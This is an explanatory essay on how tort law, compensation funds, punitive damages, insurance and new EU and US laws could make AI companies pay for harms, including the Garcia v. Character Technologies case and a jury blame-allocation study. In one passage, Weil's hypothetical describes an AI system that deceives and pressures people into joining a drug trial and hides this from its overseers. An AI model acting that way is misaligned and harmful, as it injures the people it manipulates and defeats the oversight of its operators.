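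Some contributions to harm are too remote for any of these rules to cover. In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), law professor Gabriel Weil gives the example of Meta publishing an AI model that helps Chinese laboratories start catching up with the leaders. OpenAI then hurries to stay ahead, takes less care, and releases a system that does harm. Weil thinks no court could plausibly hold Meta liable, even though its decision was one of the causes. He also doubts that tort law, under which people sue for compensation, can deal with political disinformation or election interference.

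### Three compensation funds

Lawmakers can avoid some of these problems by making a whole industry pay. Hilbert points to three American models.

Under the Superfund law of 1980, the government can make companies pay for cleaning up hazardous waste without proving that they were careless. It can pursue the companies that produced the waste, some of those that transported it, and the owners of the site. Courts usually hold each company liable for the whole cleanup unless it proves that its part of the pollution can be separated from the rest. A company that has paid can sue the others for their shares.

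Congress created the vaccine injury fund in 1986, and a tax on every dose pays for it. Claimants don't have to show that a manufacturer was at fault. For listed injuries that appear soon enough after vaccination, the fund presumes the vaccine was the cause. Hilbert reports that about 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding about whether the vaccine caused the injury.

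U.S. nuclear operators share the cost of nuclear accidents under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Each operator buys private insurance, currently about $500 million per site. If an accident costs more than that, all the operators must contribute, up to roughly $160 million per reactor. Together, the insurance and contributions provide about $16 billion. The operators owe nothing beyond this, and Congress would have to decide how to cover the rest.

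Each approach would suit a different part of the AI industry. The Superfund approach needs records of who contributed, which a stock exchange has after a flash crash. The vaccine approach needs injuries that officials can recognize and link to a product, and this would be hard to do for anxiety or distrust. The nuclear approach works best with a few large companies, such as the developers of the most advanced models. Those companies would have a reason to watch one another, because they would all pay for any one company's accident.

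A fund can compensate people without doing much to prevent harm. Suppose the two hundred chatbot firms contribute equally, and one firm could spend $200,000 on a safety measure that would reduce claims by $2 million. If the fund passed the saving on to all its members, the firm's own contribution would fall by only $10,000, so it would have no financial reason to act. The fund would need to charge safer firms less, so someone would have to measure how safe each firm is.

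### Careless makers and defective products

Negligence is the natural rule for Types 2 and 3, but victims must identify a precaution the company should have taken. In a summary of his research, *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil notes that "don't build the system" doesn't count as such a precaution under current US law. If nobody yet knows how to prevent a kind of failure, a company that followed the usual practices may owe nothing.

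In a product liability case, the victim has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm. In principle, it doesn't matter how careful the maker was. But many American courts call a design defective only if a reasonable, safer design was available, so the two sides argue about many of the same questions as in a negligence case. Courts also disagree about whether software is a product.

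In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida considered that question for Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play characters. Sewell Setzer III was 14 when he started using the app in April 2023. His mother, Megan Garcia, says he became addicted to it within a couple of months and grew withdrawn. He died by suicide in February 2024, moments after exchanging messages with a chatbot that played a character from *Game of Thrones*. Garcia sued the company, its two founders, and Google, where the founders had worked on similar technology.

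In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims go ahead. She had to assume at that stage that Garcia's allegations were true, so she did not decide what had caused Sewell's death. She did decide several legal questions:

- **Product:** Courts don't generally treat words and ideas as products. But Garcia also complained about the app's design, including its failure to check users' ages and its chatbots' human mannerisms, such as stuttering. Conway held that the app was a product as far as the claims concerned such defects.
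- **Speech:** The defendants argued that the constitutional right to free speech protected the chatbots' output. Conway was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech at that stage.
- **Duty:** The defendants owed a duty of care because, on Garcia's account, they had created a foreseeable risk that they were in a position to control.
- **Suppliers:** Google could be liable as the maker of a component if, as Garcia alleged, it had contributed technology to the app and helped to build it in.

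The defective-design claim did not depend on whether the makers expected harm, so it could succeed whether the case resembled Type 2, 3 or 4. This helps victims who have no access to internal documents.

The case never reached a jury. Character Technologies, its founders and Google agreed to settle in January 2026, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the agreement or reopen the lawsuit. The companies also agreed to settle cases in Colorado, New York and Texas, and the court documents did not disclose the terms, according to the Jamaica Gleaner's *Google and chatbot maker Character to settle lawsuit alleging chatbot pushed teen* (2026). As a result, no court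 has decided whether the app was defective or caused the death, and other courts don't have to follow Conway's ruling.

Another difficulty, which Hilbert identifies, is that product liability traditionally concerns defects that existed when the product left its maker. This suits products that don't change after sale, such as toasters, but a company may update an AI system every week, and other people may modify it. A victim may struggle to show which version caused the harm and who was responsible for it.

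### When ordinary damages are too small

Punitive damages are the best match for Type 4, willful indifference. In *K.G.M. v. Meta*, the jury could award them for conscious disregard of people's safety, without finding that the companies wanted to hurt anyone.

Punitive damages can also correct for victims who never sue. If only one victim in ten recovers anything, the company pays for a tenth of the harm. To make it pay for all of it, a court would have to award each successful plaintiff ten times their loss, with one part as compensation and nine as punitive damages. That 9-to-1 ratio is about the highest American courts normally allow. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If only one victim in fifty recovered anything, the necessary ratio would be 49 to 1.

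Punitive damages do nothing about harm for which nobody can sue, and they give a company another reason not to investigate its own product.

### Crimes by users and harm by states

Criminal law covers the culprits in Type 5, but a victim who wants compensation may have to sue the company that made the tool.

A careless party may not be liable for harm caused by someone else's deliberate crime. The main exception is a crime that the careless party should have guarded against. For example, a hotel can still be liable if its clerk gives a guest's room key to a stranger who attacks the guest. An AI company would be in a similar position if it released a model that its own tests showed could help people make biological weapons. Weil thinks Meta could plausibly be liable if terrorists built such a weapon with a modified version of one of its models. A company whose writing assistant improved a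 fraudster's emails would have a much better defence.

Victims can also accuse a company of aiding and abetting. Under the test in Conway's *Garcia* order, someone else must have committed the wrong, and the defendant must have actually known about it and given substantial assistance. Carelessly failing to notice the wrong isn't enough, and neither is providing routine services. In *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023), the Supreme Court rejected a claim that social media companies had aided an attack by the Islamic State, whose members had used the same services as everyone else. Conway treated Google differently because the company had allegedly tailored its computing services to Character Technologies, and Google's researchers had studied the dangers of the underlying model.

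Under this test, Anthropic would probably not be liable for helping the extortionist who misused Claude, because it offered a general service and acted once it discovered the crimes.

For Type 6, immunity usually blocks a claim against the state itself. Weil adds that lawsuits would also be much less effective if a government nationalized its AI companies. Private companies might be unable to keep out foreign governments' hackers no matter how much liability they faced, so he accepts that some regulation and government help with security may be necessary.

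### Why liability weakens as the harm grows

Even a perfect legal rule can't make a company pay more than it has. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) analyses how this affects companies' behaviour. A defendant is "judgment proof" if it can't pay everything it owes. Someone with $30,000 can lose no more from an accident that does $100,000 of damage than from one that does $30,000. Shavell's larger example is an electricity company with $100 million in assets that decides to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost billions, but the company can lose only its $100 million.

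Suppose an AI company's product has a 1% chance of doing $100 billion of harm, and a precaution costing $100 million would halve that chance. The precaution would reduce the expected harm by

0.005 × $100 billion = $500 million

Society would gain five times what the precaution costs. But if the company is worth $10 billion, it can't pay more than that, so the precaution reduces its own expected payment by only

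0.005 × $10 billion = $50 million

A company that cared only about money would skip the precaution. It would be worth taking only if the company had more than $20 billion to lose.

This calculation assumes strict liability. Shavell showed that the problem is less severe under negligence, because a company that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts considered the precaution enough care, taking it would reduce the company's expected payment from 1% of its worth to zero. A company worth more than $10 billion would therefore take the precaution. For a company worth $15 billion, the precaution would reduce the expected payment by $150 million under negligence but only $75 million under strict liability.

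The largest AI companies are worth far more than $20 billion, so they could in theory pay for the harm in this example. But much of that value depends on future profits, which might disappear after a disaster. The damages from a large enough catastrophe would exceed any company's assets, and if it destroyed the courts or killed everyone, nobody could sue.

Insurance could help. If the company had to insure itself for the full $100 billion, a fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it, so the company would save money by taking the precaution. But this works only if the insurer can check whether the company took it. Otherwise, the premium is the same either way, and the company has even less reason to be careful because the insurer would pay for an accident. Shavell reached a similar conclusion about compulsory insurance in *Minimum asset requirements and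 compulsory liability insurance* (2005).

Companies with few assets also have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. In Shavell's earlier example, seven-tenths of the premium on a $100,000 policy would cover losses that a person with $30,000 couldn't pay anyway. Governments could instead bar companies without enough money from risky work, but this would exclude some small companies that could pay for the risk they create but not for the worst possible accident. Shavell also considered safety regulation, criminal penalties, and making other parties, such as a parent company, liable. He thought every remedy was imperfect and that a combination would probably work best.

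### Making companies pay for near misses

Weil proposes to charge companies for catastrophic risks before a catastrophe happens. In his example, an AI system runs a clinical trial of a risky drug and can't find enough volunteers. It deceives and pressures people into taking part, and hides this from its human overseers. A hundred participants suffer harm averaging $100,000 each, or $10 million in total. The system is clearly not doing what its operators wanted, and they could not have been confident that its failure would be this small.

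Suppose a jury finds that using the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Weil would let the participants collect this amount as punitive damages, or $20 million each on top of their compensation.

Weil combines this with strict liability for advanced AI and compulsory insurance. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, he compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger, which already carry strict liability. The required insurance would increase with a system's dangerous abilities. A developer could release a system only if it persuaded an insurer to provide coverage or investors to put up enough money instead.

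Current law is an obstacle to basing punitive damages on harm that never happened. Punitive damages require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no case in which a court has calculated them this way. In his example, punitive damages would be 200 times the compensation. He thinks courts have the power to change the rules but that legislation is more likely to succeed. With a statute, companies would also know in advance what they might owe, which matters because the prospect of paying changes their behaviour.

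Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung gave tort law a smaller role in an article that Weil responded to. By his account, they expect it mainly to fill gaps until regulation arrives. They doubt that it can deal with very large harms or keep up with the technology, and they worry that strict liability would slow innovation. They also point out that an irrational developer might go ahead despite the risk of a lawsuit.

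Weil replies that strict liability discourages a project only if its risks exceed its benefits, and that governments can subsidize research that benefits everyone. He also thinks strict liability gives companies a reason to invent better precautions, whereas negligence requires only established ones. This argument is good when applied to large companies. For a company that couldn't pay for the harm, Shavell's analysis supports negligence, because strict liability gives such a company a weaker reason to take existing precautions than negligence does.

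Estimating the risk is a more serious difficulty. The punitive damages would have been $200 million if the jury had put the chance of catastrophe at 0.02%, and $20 billion if it had put the chance at 2%. Weil admits that nobody has a good method for making such estimates, but argues that regulators need them too. A jury would at least have seen how the system failed, while a regulator has to decide beforehand.

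The proposal also depends on near misses being common. The $2 billion award matches the risk only if the smaller failure was certain to happen. If it had a one-in-ten chance, a developer deciding whether to use the system would expect to pay only $200 million for a $2 billion risk. Correcting this would take a $20 billion award, which would bankrupt a company worth $10 billion and bring back the original problem.

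Readers of Weil's summary also worried that companies might learn to prevent embarrassing small failures without making a catastrophe less likely. Weil agreed this could happen. He would base punitive damages on how closely the two risks are connected, so a company would pay heavily only if the best precautions against the smaller harm would also have reduced the larger risk. He also accepted that his approach works poorly where near misses are rare. Compulsory insurance helps somewhat, because a company pays the premium whether or not anything goes wrong.

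Van der Merwe et al. suggested that the Price-Anderson Act could be a model for AI. Weil objects that engineers know how to make nuclear plants safe, whereas nobody knows how to make AI of unlimited ability safe, so developers should keep bearing the risk of a disaster. But no insurer could pay out $1 trillion, so any insurance requirement would need an upper limit. The public would bear most of the losses above that limit, whether or not a statute capped the company's liability.

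### The law in December 2026

The EU's new Product Liability Directive will make it easier to sue over defective AI. It applies to products that reach the market after 8 December 2026, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, but a substantial modification or update could bring one under the new rules, as Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) notes. An AI model already on sale might therefore come under the new rules with its next major version.

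The directive's no-fault liability covers software, including AI. Victims can claim for psychological harm and for property damage of any amount, according to the law blog Inside Privacy. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a product was defective if the company refuses, or if technical complexity makes the defect too hard to prove and the victim shows a defect was likely. Companies liable for the same damage can be jointly and severally liable.

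A manufacturer can still defend itself by proving that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law excludes this defence. Some Type 3 harms may therefore remain uncompensated. Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* reports that many governments have been slow to adopt the necessary national laws. Until a country adopts them, people there generally can't enforce the directive against a private company.

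The European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 for claims based on fault. It would have helped victims obtain evidence about high-risk AI systems, and in some cases courts would have presumed that a company's breach of duty caused what the system did. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Victims of discrimination or purely financial loss therefore still depend mainly on other laws, which vary between countries.

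American lawmakers have proposed both expanding and limiting AI developers' liability. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for defective design or a failure to warn. A Rhode Island bill from the same year would have made developers strictly liable for some injuries to people who weren't using the system. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, introduced in June 2025, would protect developers from many lawsuits over mistakes by AI tools that professionals such as doctors and lawyers use. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how its system works, and it would lose the protection if it acted recklessly.

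No US state has enacted strict liability for AI products, according to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026). California's AB 316 removes only the defence that an AI acted autonomously. In discrimination cases over important decisions that automated systems influenced, a 2026 Colorado law assigns fault to developers and deployers according to their part in the harm.

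In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues wrote that it was unclear how well existing liability law fits general-purpose AI. The major American cases have not resolved the question since, because *Garcia* ended in a settlement and *K.G.M.* is under appeal.

### How jurors divide the fault

When several parties contribute to a harm, an American jury often has to assign each a percentage of the fault. An AI system can't be one of those parties because it isn't a legal person. Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens to the blame people would otherwise give the AI.

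They recruited 199 Americans online and gave each of them two of four written cases: a scam involving a fake kidnapping, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and lost business data. The experiment had three phases:

1. Participants divided the fault among the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI itself.
2. They learned that the AI could not legally be at fault, and divided the fault again among the other three.
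3. They learned the rules for turning fault into money and divided it once more, while a calculator showed what each party would pay or receive.

In the first phase, 36% of participants blamed the AI in at least one case. They blamed it in 97 of the 389 verdicts that Nguyen and colleagues analysed. Participants blamed the AI more often in the two cases where the deploying company had helped to cause the harm. How human the participants considered AI systems made little difference.

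Three participants gave the same first verdict on the leaked manuscript: 10% to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. They then redistributed the AI's share very differently.

| Participant | Victim | Deployer | User |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gave the AI's whole share to the deployer | 10% | 55% | 35% |
| Increased everyone's share in proportion | 12% | 47% | 41% |
| Moved fault onto the victim and user | 25% | 30% | 45% |

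If the loss were $100,000 and the court reduced compensation by the victim's share of the fault, the victim would be entitled to $90,000 under the first participant's verdict and $75,000 under the third's.

Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage". If the deployer ought to absorb all of the AI's fault, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 verdicts (73%). If a proportional increase for everyone is fair, it leaked in 26 of 95 (27%). The larger figure depends on the view that a company should answer for its AI as it would for an employee. Some of the shift may also come from people changing their minds, since no comparison group answered the same question twice.

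The third phase tested whether people adjust the facts to get the payment they want. A small change in fault can greatly change compensation under some American rules, such as those where a victim who bears at least half of the fault may receive nothing. One participant lowered the victim's share from 50% to 49%, which restored the compensation, but gave almost the same explanation as before. Only 10 of 258 verdicts crossed such a threshold after participants learned about it, compared with 3 of 131 where participants learned only about rules without thresholds.

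Across all the rules, Nguyen and colleagues estimated that learning about a threshold made a result on the victim's side of it 3.9 percentage points more likely, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3 to 7.6. The estimates for individual rules were too uncertain to show an effect, and for one of them the interval reached almost 15 points. The participants also didn't hear lawyers or discuss the case with other jurors, so a real jury might behave differently.

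Nguyen and colleagues recommend joint and several liability for companies and users who carelessly deploy or use generative AI. Victims could then collect from the company even if jurors had shifted some of its blame to a user with no money. They argue that jurors would be unlikely to find an innocent company at fault just so the victim could collect. The rule would not help in the 23 verdicts where jurors shifted blame only to the victim, because victims would still lose compensation for their own share of the fault.
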